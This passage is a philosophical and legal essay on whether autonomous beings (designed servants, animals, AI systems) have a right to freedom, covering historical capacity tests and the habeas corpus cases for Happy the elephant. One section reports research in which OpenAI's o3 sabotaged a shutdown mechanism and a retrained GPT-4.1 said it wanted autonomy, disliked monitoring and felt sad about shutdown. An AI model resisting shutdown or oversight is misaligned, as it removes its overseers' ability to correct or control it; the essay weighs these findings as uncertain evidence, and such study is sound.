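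Schwitzgebel and Garza also think such an AI needs time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them. They compare two space probes, both conscious and as intelligent as we are, which fly joyfully into the Sun to collect scientific data. One wakes up already wanting to do this and sets off at once. The other grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with different values, and chooses solar science as a career. The two may end up differing only in their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe's choice is more autonomous. Petersen could agree that the laundry lover should be able to question her work, but he expects her to be about as likely to reason herself out of it as we are to give up food and sex. A right to leave does her little good if her designer has made sure that she will hardly ever want to use it.

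Bales considers the case most favourable to Petersen, in which the servants are happy, free to leave, and never have to do anything immoral. He thinks their autonomy is still impaired, and gives two reasons:

- A servant who vacuums only because someone else wants a clean room has desires that are all derived from another person's. She doesn't respond properly to her own value, and so lacks self-respect.
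- Her makers gave her these desires because it suited them, which shows a lack of respect for her agency.

The first reason doesn't fit Petersen's robot well, because she loves laundry for its own sake and might wash clothes that nobody needed. Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, also argues that it is unethical to program artificial agents of human-level intelligence to be our obedient servants. According to Bales, Chomanski attributes the impaired autonomy in cases like that of Hill's wife to obsession. Bales attributes it to servility, and he is probably right, since a woman obsessed with chess is at least pursuing something of her own.

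The second reason depends on the premise that most deeply divides Bales from Petersen. Petersen thinks that how autonomous someone is depends on what her mind is like now, including whether she can reflect on her desires. Bales assumes that it also depends on how she came to have those desires and on her relations with other people. He supports this with Alfred Mele's example of Ann, a naturally hard-working graduate student, and Beth, who becomes Ann's psychological twin after a dean has her hypnotised. Only Ann seems autonomous. Schwitzgebel and Garza side with Bales when they distinguish between the two probes.

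Beth's case doesn't settle the matter, because the dean overwrote desires she already had, and Petersen condemns that too. A better test is to compare the naturally evolved laundry lover with her duplicate. If both said one day that they no longer wanted to do laundry, it would be very strange to think that only the first had a right to leave. Petersen's premise therefore seems the better account of who has a right to freedom. Bales may still be right that makers can show disrespect by creating a person for their own convenience, even if she turns out to be fully autonomous. His paper is about whether to create such servants, not how to treat them once they exist.

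An engineer could try to avoid the dispute by building a servant that can't reflect on its values. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the engineer should then also leave out consciousness, pleasure and pain, so that there is little reason to worry about its moral status. That is good advice, but an engineer could ignore it and build a servant that felt a great deal of pleasure and pain but could never form the idea of being free. The capacity criterion would give that servant no claim to freedom. A defender of the criterion would need a separate objection to building the servant, or some other ground for its freedom.

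### Changing what an animal wants

Most animals presumably can't examine their desires. If tampering with those desires can still wrong them, the wrong doesn't require reflective autonomy. Wilcox (2022) argues in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals* that it can. In one of his examples, someone operates on a dog's brain so that it wants a walk only once a week. In another, an experimenter shocks a monkey whenever she approaches her infant, until she no longer wants to touch it. These animals suffer in other ways too, so Wilcox also imagines someone painlessly altering a sleeping wild animal's brain without making it any less satisfied. He thinks the animal is still worse off.

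Some philosophers would say that the dog has lost a desire natural to its species. Wilcox objects that individual animals can have good lives that are atypical of their kind, and mentions a wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog. The appeal to nature also explains only what is wrong with the content of the new desire, whereas he wants to know what is wrong with how the animal came to have it.

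Wilcox begins with how an animal usually acquires a desire. She has a sensation, comes to believe that something is pleasant or unpleasant, and then wants it or avoids it. She has some control over this because she can decide where to go and can spit out a sour fruit. Brain surgery bypasses this process. Forced conditioning uses it, but prevents her from getting away from the sensation. In both cases she has less control, and the resulting desire is less her own. But Wilcox sees nothing wrong with using biscuits to teach a dog to walk calmly on a lead, since the dog can refuse the biscuit.

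Wilcox's theory apparently implies that a pill that cures a dog's terror of fireworks harms the dog slightly, though it benefits the dog much more. It is hard to see any harm there. His theory does better with a zoo that drugs an elephant so that she no longer wants to walk further than her pen allows. Cochrane holds that freedom is good for most animals only as a means, which implies that the drug would be as good as a bigger pen if she were equally comfortable either way. Most of us would think that the zoo had solved its own problem by altering the elephant. If that wrongs her, then the fact that she acts on her own desires is enough for her to be wronged in this way, even if she cannot endorse or reject those desires.

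Wilcox presents his argument as a sketch and admits that it doesn't yet explain why addiction is bad for animals. It also barely applies to breeding, because a breeder doesn't interrupt anything the puppy was already doing. Petersen points out that Labradors really want to fetch, even though people bred them to want it. Bales doesn't condemn this either, because a Labrador has plenty of other desires and often wants to keep fetching after its owner wants to stop.

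### A desire for freedom that someone installed

Suppose the company that built Andrew, the robot in Asimov's story, had designed him to want freedom because customers found that charming. The attorney in the story could then argue that the wish isn't really Andrew's.

A desire can be someone's own even if they didn't choose what caused it. Nobody chose to dislike being held down, and most people who value independence learned to from their parents, their friends or the country they grew up in. A designer is an unusual sort of cause, but Petersen remarks that it would be very odd if our moral standing depended on whether God had designed us. Bales agrees that a divine designer need not have impaired his autonomy. The attorney therefore has to explain what is wrong with design in particular as the cause of a desire.

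The attorney could say that the company acted for its own profit. Bales objects to makers who direct a being's agency toward their own desires, but a wish for freedom gives Andrew a reason to leave the people who paid for him. The attorney could say instead that Andrew can't get rid of the wish. According to Bales, Mele seems to hold that a desire implanted at creation is compelled if the being is practically unable to shed it. Bales notes that our desires for food and warmth may be like this too, and that we can still be autonomous because we have many other desires we can give up. Even if Andrew's wish were compelled, it wouldn't follow that anybody could own him, just as nobody thinks a hungry man has a weaker claim to eat because he can't get rid of his desire for food.

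The attorney's best argument is that Andrew may not want freedom at all. A company could build a machine that says it wants freedom but wants nothing, so Andrew's words would be poor evidence of what he wants. The same worry applies to experiments on what AI systems say they want. But this argument only gives a reason to doubt that Andrew has the desire. If he does have it, it is no less a desire for freedom because someone installed it.

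The company might also recall Andrew and delete his wish for freedom. Petersen would condemn this, because it gives an existing person servile desires that the person would have opposed. Petersen's distinction may be hard to apply to AI systems that learn gradually, since Bales notes that training might overwrite desires a system already has. If the right to freedom depended on the desire for it, deleting that desire would end Andrew's right, but if the right depends on the capacity, he keeps it as long as he could come to want freedom again.

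For the same reason, we can decide whether anyone may own the laundry lover without first deciding whether her devotion is authentic. If she is free and really does prefer laundry, she can go on doing it, but if someone owns her and she later wants to leave, she will need the owner's permission.

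## How capacity tests have been used, and what they can show

Slaveholders and colonial governments often defended their power by saying that the people they controlled could not govern themselves. Anyone who wants courts to test for autonomy therefore has to explain why courts would be less likely to misuse the test.

### Slaves by nature

In *The Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. He thought a natural slave can follow another person's reasoning but cannot reason for himself. In his ranking, the slave has "no deliberative faculty at all", a woman has one without authority, and a child has one that is still immature. He concluded that natural slaves are better off with a master, just as tame animals are better off under human rule.

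Aristotle knew that Greek slavery did not follow this test. The Greeks enslaved prisoners of war, and he accepted that a man captured in an unjust war might not deserve to be a slave. He also thought that nature tries to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, so that some slaves have the souls of free men. And he thought we cannot see the beauty of a soul as we see the beauty of a body. But he proposed no way to identify people who had been wrongly enslaved.

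It is also puzzling that Aristotle could believe this of most foreigners. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, points out that Aristotle credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and must have known that the Persian king Xerxes had organised an enormous invasion of Greece. Heath proposes that a natural slave lacks only one kind of reasoning. Such a person can work out how to make a pot, or how to do a particular thing he considers noble, but cannot weigh all the moral considerations that go into living well as a whole.

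This makes Aristotle more consistent, but it also makes his test almost impossible for a slave to pass. Anything a slave builds or organises shows the wrong kind of reasoning, and his master decides whether he lives well. Heath remarks that northern Europeans like himself would also be natural slaves by this standard.

### Indians, barbarians and children

In 1550, Charles I of Spain ordered his conquests in the Americas to stop while a panel of theologians and jurists met at Valladolid to consider whether they were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquests. He had already written in *Concerning the Just Cause of the War Against the Indians* (1547) that the Indians were as inferior to the Spanish in prudence and virtue "as children to adults, or women to men".

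*On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, another translation of the same work, includes a list of great minds as part of his evidence. He names the Roman poet Lucan, the two Senecas, the Muslim philosopher Averroes and King Alfonso the astronomer. He was comparing the most gifted people to have lived in Spain over about fifteen centuries with ordinary Indians. Nobody proposed to conquer the Spaniards, although most of them would also have failed this comparison.

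Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, answered Sepúlveda with facts about how Indians lived. *In Defense of the Indians* describes great cities with kings, judges and laws, where people bought, sold and lent. He argued that the Indians had properly organised states long before they heard the word "Spaniard", and that even if they were barbarians in some sense, it did not follow that others had to govern them. This was a good answer, but in giving it Las Casas accepted that the ability to govern oneself was the right test. A people with no cities or judges would have found it harder to prove its case. The panel never reached a collective decision.

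Three centuries later, Mill made a similar exception to his principle that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. He said it applied only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children and also what he called backward societies, whose people he thought were still in a kind of childhood. He thought despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded, but only until free discussion could improve them. Mill was not defending slavery, and his conditions would condemn many colonial governments. But he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and he did not say who besides the despot would decide when a society had matured. He also judged whole societies at once, so an Indian lawyer who could have argued with him on equal terms would still have been subject to despotic rule until the rest of his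 society was judged ready.

The American mathematician Albert Taylor Bledsoe turned the idea into a general rule and used it to defend slavery. In his *Essay on Liberty and Slavery* (1856), he claimed that nobody has a right until the ability needed to enjoy it is "suitably developed or acquired". A child, he argued, has no right to think for himself until his mind has developed, and no right to go where he pleases until he has learned to walk. He inferred that all human beings are born equally *without* freedom. He then asked whether Senator William Seward, who believed in an inalienable right to liberty, would let black people vote if he were founding a state in Mississippi. Bledsoe expected his readers to be horrified at the thought of a black legislature.

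Bledsoe's example of a baby works against his argument. A baby who cannot walk has no use for a right to walk about, but nobody may buy her. Her parents control her for her own good and have to stop when she grows up, whereas a slave's master controlled him for profit until one of them died. The question about voting rests on the same mistake, because even if some adults were unfit to vote, it would not follow that anybody could own them.

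### The same idea used to set people free

Pope Paul III issued *Sublimis Deus* in 1537, after priests in the Spanish colonies complained that colonists were enslaving Indians on the pretext that they were less than human. He reasoned that God made human beings for eternal life, which they can reach only through faith, so everyone with a human nature must be capable of receiving the faith. He called the Indians "true men" and said that, according to his information, they were eager to convert. He declared that nobody was allowed to take their liberty or property, even if they remained outside the faith.

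The bull, or papal decree, combines the two approaches to freedom. The pope infers capacity from status, reasoning that anyone who is human must be able to receive the faith, and he cites the Indians' eagerness for it as supporting evidence. Translators disagree about which claim by the colonists he was answering. In John-Charles Duffy and Benjamin Phillips's version, the colonists say that the Indians lack the Catholic faith. In an older version, *Sublimus Dei*, they say that the Indians are incapable of receiving it, and only this is a claim about capacity. The bull had little effect. Under pressure from the Spanish government, the pope revoked a related document that excommunicated anyone who enslaved Indians.

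William Ellery Channing, a Unitarian minister in Boston, made a fuller argument in the 1830s in *A Human Being Cannot Be Justly Owned*. He grants that people differ in strength, intelligence and virtue, but thinks these differences are nothing compared with what people share, which is a rational nature, a conscience, and the capacity to improve both without limit. He argues that if greater ability gave one person a right to own another, hardly anyone would be safe, since almost everyone has a superior in something. He also points out that a slave's child may turn out cleverer or better than the master.

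Channing's most original argument is that if a master had a real right to his slave, the slave would have a duty to stay even when unguarded, because rights imply duties. An African who escaped his chains and fled home would then be a thief, just as if he had stolen his owner's purse. This is plainly false, as Channing expects readers to see at once.

However, the argument about duties works only for beings who can have duties. A horse that jumps a fence violates no duty either, but its owner can say that this is because horses have no duties. Channing would have agreed, since he says that we cannot be owned "as a tree or a brute". His defence of freedom depends on moral autonomy, so it does not change the status of animals. It also relies on the claim that all human beings share a rational nature, so it protects a severely disabled boy only if he has that nature even though he cannot use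 it.

Others said that slaves might be free one day but were not ready yet. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay answered this kind of argument in an 1825 essay on Milton, while defending the English revolutionaries of the 1640s. He compared politicians who would withhold freedom until people are fit for it to the fool who resolved not to enter the water until he could swim. A prisoner leaving a dark cell, he wrote, cannot at first bear daylight or recognise faces, but the cure is to let him get used to the sun. If people must wait for freedom until they become wise and good as slaves, "they may indeed wait forever".

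This argument is strong wherever people acquire an ability by using it. In those cases, helplessness before release or clumsiness after it is poor evidence of what someone could learn to do. It does not show that every being would learn if freed, since some animals, such as tapirs, would not learn to take part in politics. Macaulay did not apply the argument everywhere. In 1833 he told the House of Commons that Britain could not give India representative institutions, and he accepted despotism there as the only alternative.

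### Whether the criterion was at fault

One could blame this on the people who applied the tests. They judged whole populations by their supposed averages, stood to gain from finding people incapable, and helped to produce the incapacity they claimed to find. Several Southern states, for example, made it a crime to teach slaves to read. By contrast, modern disability law requires assessors to offer help before they decide someone lacks capacity.

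American slavery classified people by formal status, without testing their capacity. A child was a slave if her mother was, whatever the child's abilities. Frederick Douglass, who published his *Narrative* in 1845 and was soon lecturing to large audiences in Britain, should have passed any test of capacity, but he legally remained a slave until his British friends bought his freedom in 1846. Men like Bledsoe used the claim about ability to excuse this system, though a fair test would have freed enormous numbers of enslaved people.

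But better measurement would not have solved the whole problem. As Heath says, even if some people had fitted Aristotle's description, enslaving them would have been unjust. A criterion that makes the capacity necessary for freedom would wrongly deny these people freedom even if the examiner made no mistakes.

A criterion that treats the capacity as sufficient for freedom, but not necessary, avoids this fault, but people may forget that someone who fails could still have a right to freedom on other grounds. If a legal system treats everyone as property until they pass, a court may say that failing proves nothing and still return someone who failed to her owner.

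Formal status has some practical advantages. It is much easier to check whether someone is human than whether she deliberates well, and an official with a grudge has less room to cheat. But the colonists whom Paul III condemned evaded even this test by denying that Indians were human.

### What a mirror can show

Modern tests involve experiments. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the best-known one in 1970, when he marked the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees and watched what they did in front of a mirror once they woke. An animal that uses the mirror to find and touch a mark on its own head apparently understands that it is seeing itself.

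Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave this test to three female Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo (*Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, 2006). They installed a mirror about two and a half metres square, so that an elephant could see her whole body. Maxine, Patty and Happy first explored the mirror and looked behind it. None of them treated the reflection as another elephant, and they began to do things that suggested they were examining themselves, such as looking inside their own mouths. The experimenters then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible mark on the other, to check that she was not just reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. Happy repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk, but Maxine and Patty did not.

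One success out of three shows that at least one elephant could pass the test, as the title claims, but it is very weak evidence of how common the ability is. If we treat the three as a random sample of Asian elephants, a 95% confidence interval for the proportion that would pass runs from about 1% to 91%. Failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because Maxine and Patty may have noticed the cross and not cared. Elephants regularly cover themselves with mud and dust, and many chimpanzees fail the test too.

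A later experiment probably bears more directly on Steven Wise's requirement that an animal have at least a dim sense that it is she who is trying to get something. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success in a novel transfer task* (2017), Rachel Dale and Plotnik asked twelve elephants in Thailand to stand on a mat and hand a stick to a person. When the stick was tied to the mat, an elephant had to step off the mat before handing it over. The elephants stepped off in 42 of 48 such trials, but in only 3 of 48 when the stick was loose. They seem to have understood that their own bodies were in the way of what they were trying to do.

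Lawyers for captive elephants cite this kind of research through expert affidavits, and it supports the claim that elephants have practical autonomy. But neither experiment, including the one in which Happy recognised herself, measured whether an elephant wants to leave a zoo or objects to being owned by one.

### What AI systems say about autonomy

Unlike an elephant, a language model can produce an answer to the question. The company Anthropic has published welfare assessments of some of its Claude models, which include what the models say about their own situation. For the assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it brought in Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status. Eleos interviewed the model and reported in *Why model self-reports are insufficient—and why we studied them anyway* (2025) that its answers were extremely suggestible. The model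 would talk as if it were conscious or deny being conscious, depending on where the conversation led.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, included interviews with three instances of the model before its release. Its answers included an estimate of 15% to 20% for the chance that it was conscious. They also included requests for some form of memory or continuity, the ability to refuse conversations in its own interest, and a voice in decisions about it. The last two requests at least resemble a desire for self-direction.

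Other researchers have looked at behaviour. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. It may have been trying to keep itself running, or only to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025). When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. It seems to have been trying to finish its task, which does not require any interest in its own survival.

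Training a model on examples that don't mention freedom can change what it says about freedom. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua, Jan Betley, Samuel Marks and Owain Evans further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that ordinarily denies being conscious, on examples in which it claimed to be conscious. The retrained model then said that it wanted autonomy, did not want its developer to control it, felt sad about being shut down, and disliked having its reasoning monitored. None of these opinions was in the training examples, and the original GPT-4.1 did not express them. The same procedure had weaker effects on two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

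GPT-4.1's answers after the extra training may reflect the human writing it learned from, in which characters who say they are conscious usually want to be free as well. A model trained to say it is conscious will then tend to say it wants freedom too. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the extra training released wishes GPT-4.1 already had, but it also casts doubt on the model's original denials. Those followed OpenAI's own training and may have been no more informative than the later answers.

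Such evidence can be weak. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model wants to be free. If it does, it will say that it wants to be free in 90% of interviews. If it doesn't, it will still say this in 80% of them, because people in its training data talk that way. Hearing it say this raises our estimate from 10% to only about 11%, by Bayes' theorem. If the developer had trained it to deny having any wishes, we would learn just as little from a denial. The statements of Colonel Lloyd's slaves were similarly weak evidence, because those who hated slavery and those who didn't would both say that they were contented.

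A model's reports would be better evidence if they depended on what was happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's reports about itself are sometimes more than imitation, but they are unreliable, and noticing an inserted concept is much less than knowing what one wants.

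### Who should bear the doubt

When the evidence is this uncertain, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. The ordinary civil rule, which Cupp cited against Wise, puts it on whoever wants a change. This protects people from having to disprove every accusation, and it would spare the owner of a simple device, such as a thermostat, from having to prove that the device has no desire for freedom. But under the same rule, an animal nobody has studied will always lose, because there is no evidence of its capacities.

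Habeas corpus places the burden on the custodian once there is a serious case to answer. One good reason for this is that the custodian is often the only one who can supply the evidence. A zoo decides which scientists may study its elephants, and an AI developer decides who may examine a model and what it is trained to say. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court raised the standard of proof for committing someone to a mental hospital against his will. Because the person could lose his liberty, the state must provide clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a bare probability.

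A third approach abandons the single line. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when a being has a realistic possibility of being sentient, we should take precautions proportionate to the risk. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), suggest that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience is enough for some moral consideration. Birch, Sebo and Long are writing about sentience, and they do not claim that such a small chance would entitle a being to freedom. But the same reasoning can apply to autonomy, since we could ban the sale of a being well before we were confident enough of its autonomy to release it.

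To compare the rules, suppose a court has to decide whether to move each of 100 captive animals to a sanctuary. The animals are of different kinds, and each has a 30% chance of having the capacity for autonomy. About 30 of them have it, but nobody knows which. Keeping one of those 30 captive does 10 units of harm. Moving one of the other 70 does 2 units of harm, mostly in wasted money.

If each animal's lawyer must show that she probably has the capacity, all 100 lose, and the mistakes add up to 30 × 10 = 300 units. Moving the burden to the zoo doesn't change this by itself, because the zoo can show that each animal probably *lacks* the capacity. The burden alone matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. But if the zoo must show a 75% probability that each animal lacks the capacity, it loses every case, because it can show only 70%. All 100 animals then go to sanctuaries,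 and the mistakes add up to 70 × 2 = 140 units.

If the animals are replaced with 100 machines that do valuable work, freeing a machine that wants nothing wastes 40 units, so freeing them all would waste 70 × 40 = 2,800. A compromise might be to ban selling or deleting the machines and let them refuse tasks. If such limited protections use half a unit per being and prevent 60% of the harm to those that have the capacity, the total loss is 50 units for the protections plus 30 × 4 = 120 for the remaining harm, or 170. The total is the same for the animals.

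| | 100 animals | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 300 | 300 |
| Free all of them | 140 | 2,800 |
| Give all of them limited protections | 170 | 170 |

If the only choice is between keeping a being and freeing it, we should free it when the probability that it has the capacity exceeds *F* / (*F* + *K*), where *F* is the harm of freeing a being that lacks the capacity and *K* is the harm of keeping one that has it. The threshold is 2/12, or about 17%, for the animals and 40/50, or 80%, for the machines. This is another reason to doubt Wise's fixed line at 0.70, which stays the same however much harm either mistake would do.

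The numbers are invented, and whoever chooses them can strongly influence the result. A planter would have put the cost of freeing his slaves very high and the harm of keeping them close to zero. Someone who considers freedom a right will also object to weighing an autonomous being's captivity against an owner's money at all. The example also leaves out any harm to the 70 animals that lack the capacity, although some of them may suffer in their cages or have a claim to freedom on other grounds.

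## What courts have decided about autonomous animals

No American court has released an animal because it is autonomous, although lawyers have been asking for this since 2013. Most of the petitions have come from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which Steven Wise founded to win legal rights for animals. It has mainly represented chimpanzees and elephants because researchers have studied both for decades and can testify to their abilities.

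An ordinary lawsuit would have been hard to start, because American courts generally let animals sue only if a statute plainly allows it. Habeas corpus looked more promising. A stranger can petition on behalf of someone who can't, and the writ applies to private custodians as well as governments. It is also part of the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, so the Project could ask judges to extend it without waiting for a legislature. Judges had already used it to free people whom the law treated as property.

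The Nonhuman Rights Project seeks only limited freedom for the animals in its petitions. It accepts that an elephant can't safely be released in the Bronx, so it asks for a move to a sanctuary, where people would still look after her and keep her behind a fence. In its best-known case, it did not dispute that the zoo obeyed every welfare law. It argued that the elephant had a common-law right to bodily liberty because she was autonomous and had a complex mind, so its case depended entirely on the claim about her mind.

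### The duties objection

One of the first petitions was for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage in upstate New York. In *Lavery* (2014), a state appeal court held that Tommy was not a person, because a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties or be held responsible for breaking them. The judges based this on the idea of a social contract, in which people accept obligations to society and receive rights in return. They cited Richard Cupp, the critic of Wise's numbers, who has long defended this view of personhood.

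But infants can't bear duties either. Judge Eugene Fahey pointed out in 2018 that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant child or a parent with dementia.

The *Lavery* judges had already answered that human beings can bear duties collectively, even if some individuals cannot. Cupp similarly argues that infants and people with severe disabilities have rights as members of a human community that is generally capable of responsibility. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) agreed in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, a case about an elephant named Happy, writing that animals cannot meet legal obligations individually or collectively.

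This answer gives up the original argument. If everyone has to earn her rights by accepting duties, a newborn hasn't earned any. If it is enough that other humans can accept duties, the newborn has rights because she is human, whether or not she can accept duties herself. Cupp must then explain, like the philosophers who defend species membership, why abilities that other members have should protect someone who lacks them. Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented in Happy's case, added that the social contract can't explain this, because the theory doesn't let members of a species bind one another without consent.

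Wilson also relied on Hohfeld's analysis, in which one being's claim corresponds to another's duty. A law against killing eagles imposes a duty on hunters and so gives eagles a right, though eagles owe hunters nothing. A will theorist would disagree, but a group of British lawyers argued in Happy's case that a representative could act on an animal's behalf to insist on the duty or waive it.

The duties objection supports a narrower conclusion. A being that can obey the law can usually live among people without a guard, and an elephant can't. That is a good reason to send her to a sanctuary instead of releasing her, but it isn't a reason to keep her where she is.

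Cupp also worries that if courts grant animals rights because of their abilities, people may start to measure severely disabled human beings by their abilities too. This does not logically follow if the abilities are sufficient for rights but not necessary, though the history of capacity tests makes the worry reasonable.

Fahey made his remark about infants in a short opinion on renewed petitions for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. He agreed with the decision by New York's highest court not to hear the petitions, but wrote that he had struggled with its earlier refusal to take up the issue. He thought a chimpanzee might not be a person but was certainly not just a thing. In his view, the real question, which he left open, was whether an animal "who thinks and plans and appreciates life as human beings do" has a right to legal protection against arbitrary cruelty and detention. In October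 2026, after leaving the court, he filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) in support of two elephants in Hawaii.

### Happy the elephant

Happy was born in Thailand and captured when she was about a year old. She came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977 with another elephant, Grumpy, and the two lived together for 25 years. Then Patty and Maxine, who later took the mirror test with Happy, injured Grumpy so badly that the zoo put her down. Happy's next companion, Sammie, fell ill, and the zoo put her down in 2006. After that, Happy lived alone in an enclosure of about an acre next to Patty's, and the two could touch trunks through the bars.

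The Project petitioned for Happy in 2018 and submitted affidavits from elephant researchers. Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants for more than forty years, defined autonomy as self-determined behaviour based on freedom of choice. In her sense, an autonomous animal directs its actions through some internal thought process and doesn't merely react by reflex. The researchers wrote about elephants in general, and none commented on Happy's own situation. The zoo's staff replied that she was healthy, had a history of not getting on with other elephants, and became distressed when they moved her even a short distance. The trial judge called Happy "more than just a legal thing" but dismissed the petition because earlier rulings bound the court.

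New York's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal by five votes to two. DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". She held that an animal's capacity for autonomy, intelligence or emotion does not determine whether it can use the writ, because a detained person's right to use it does not depend on those abilities.

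That account is correct for human beings, since nobody tests a prisoner's autonomy before hearing his petition. But it shows only that autonomy isn't necessary, and autonomy could still be sufficient for someone who isn't human. Similarly, a French citizen may enter France because she is French, but a visa is enough for a foreigner.

Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, accused the majority of begging the question. She read it as saying that humans may use the writ because they are human and that elephants may not because they aren't. DiFiore could have given a philosophical argument for the importance of being human, but she didn't. She may have thought that judges don't need one, because they usually apply the categories they inherit. That would be a good answer if a statute had fixed the category, but DiFiore accepted that New York's courts, not its legislature, ultimately define the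 scope of the common-law writ.

DiFiore also thought the Project had undermined its own case by asking for a transfer. In New York, a court generally grants habeas corpus only to someone entitled to immediate release, and nobody proposed to release Happy. Wilson answered with old cases about children. In 1724 English judges used the writ to move ten-year-old Frances Howland from one guardian to another, although she was very unwilling to go. Fifty years later, judges sent six-year-old Anne Bissell to a school where both her parents could visit her. Like Happy, a child can't live alone, but she can still have a right not to be left with a cruel guardian.

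Wilson seems right about this. But the request to transfer Happy to a sanctuary raises a problem for arguments from autonomy. People there would still decide where she lived and which elephants she could meet. She would have more room to make her own choices than at the zoo, but the difference would be one of degree. It is easier to explain why she should move by saying the sanctuary would suit her better.

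Happy has since died, according to a headline in Fanpage.it's *La Corte suprema della Hawaii dovrà decidere se riconoscere i diritti umani*.

### Two ways to dissent

Wilson did not argue that Happy was a person. He thought the word "person" had confused everyone, since an elephant is plainly neither a human being nor a desk chair. He would have asked what the evidence showed about this particular elephant and her confinement. If it showed that the confinement might be unjust, he thought she should get a hearing, where a judge would weigh the value of keeping her there against the value of moving her. The value of keeping her would include any benefit to Happy, such as good veterinary care, and to the zoo and the public. Wilson thought the benefit to the zoo was small because it had decided to acquire no more elephants.

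He did not say that Happy would win. He also said a ruling for her would not mean that elephants in the San Diego Zoo's 1,800-acre safari park would win, because they had far more space and company. He treated autonomy mostly as a reason why bad confinement hurts Happy so much. He thought that she remembers Grumpy and knows she is alone.

DiFiore objected that a habeas court asks whether a confinement is legal, not where someone would be better off. Wilson replied that judges had used the writ to decide exactly that in disputes over children. Each description fits some cases, so the history doesn't settle which one a court should follow for an elephant.

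Rivera agreed with most of Wilson's opinion but went further. She held that an autonomous animal has a right to live free of a captivity that humans impose and that "serves no purpose other than to degrade life". She would have granted the petition without sending it back for another hearing. She wrote that confinement itself harms a being like Happy because it severely and unjustifiably limits her bodily liberty, however good her food and veterinary care are. Her opinion comes closer to the capacity criterion than any other in these cases. Under her approach, unlike Wilson's, a court could rule against even a comfortable zoo, unless the zoo had a better reason for keeping the animal than entertaining visitors.

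DiFiore complained that Rivera never defined autonomy and that the word might apply to a vast number of species. Rivera did quote Poole's definition at length, but that makes the problem worse, because her definition doesn't require even the dim sense of self that Wise included in practical autonomy. A dog deciding which way to walk probably meets it.

Both dissenters excluded dogs on the ground that they are domestic animals, bred for generations to live with people. This reasoning fits Wilson's approach fairly well, because life in a house may not harm dogs if breeding has changed what they need, though it doesn't show that a small cage suits a hen. The reasoning fits Rivera's approach badly, because a spaniel may direct its own behaviour as much as a wolf does. If selective breeding could cancel an autonomous animal's claim to freedom, a zoo could eventually breed elephants with no claim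 to leave.

### Slaves, wives and Standing Bear

Both dissenters relied on cases in which judges had used habeas corpus to free slaves. Charles Steuart bought James Somerset in Virginia and took him to England, where Somerset ran away. Steuart had men seize him and put him on a ship to Jamaica to be sold. Three abolitionists petitioned for him, and Lord Mansfield freed him in 1772. In *Lemmon v People* (1860), New York's Court of Appeals upheld the release of eight slaves whose owner had stopped in New York on the way from Virginia to Texas. Louis Napoleon, a free black abolitionist, had petitioned for them.

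These cases establish that being property doesn't prevent someone from using the writ. A zoo therefore can't win merely by proving that it owns the elephant.

Wilson also concluded that judges may free someone whom the law specifically allows others to hold. Somerset's case is weak support for this. Mansfield ruled only that Steuart had given an insufficient reason for holding Somerset, and said that slavery was so odious that only positive law could support it. Positive law is law that some authority has laid down, and New York has plenty that permits accredited zoos to keep elephants. *Lemmon* is weak support too, because the first judge relied partly on a state statute that freed slaves whose owners brought them into New York. The cases about wives fit Wilson's claim better. Catherine Marsden's husband locked her in a hayloft when the common law gave husbands authority over their wives,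 and a court ordered her release anyway.

All of these petitioners were human, and some of the judges thought this mattered. In *Lemmon*, Judge William Wright called liberty "the natural condition of men". Rivera also cited Standing Bear, a Ponca chief whom the army arrested in 1879 after he tried to return to his people's homeland. The government argued that Native Americans were not persons under the law. The federal judge consulted a dictionary, which defined "person" as a self-conscious being, especially a living human being, and concluded that Standing Bear was a person. The government had denied him a status he plainly had, and the judge corrected the mistake. The ruling helps an elephant only if one ignores the definition's reference to human beings.

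DiFiore called the comparison between slaves and elephants "odious". Wilson had tried to prevent this reaction. He began his opinion with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, and warned that people had long compared Africans to animals to excuse enslaving them. He and Rivera cited the slave cases to show how flexible the writ is, and one can accept that point without thinking elephants and slaves are alike.

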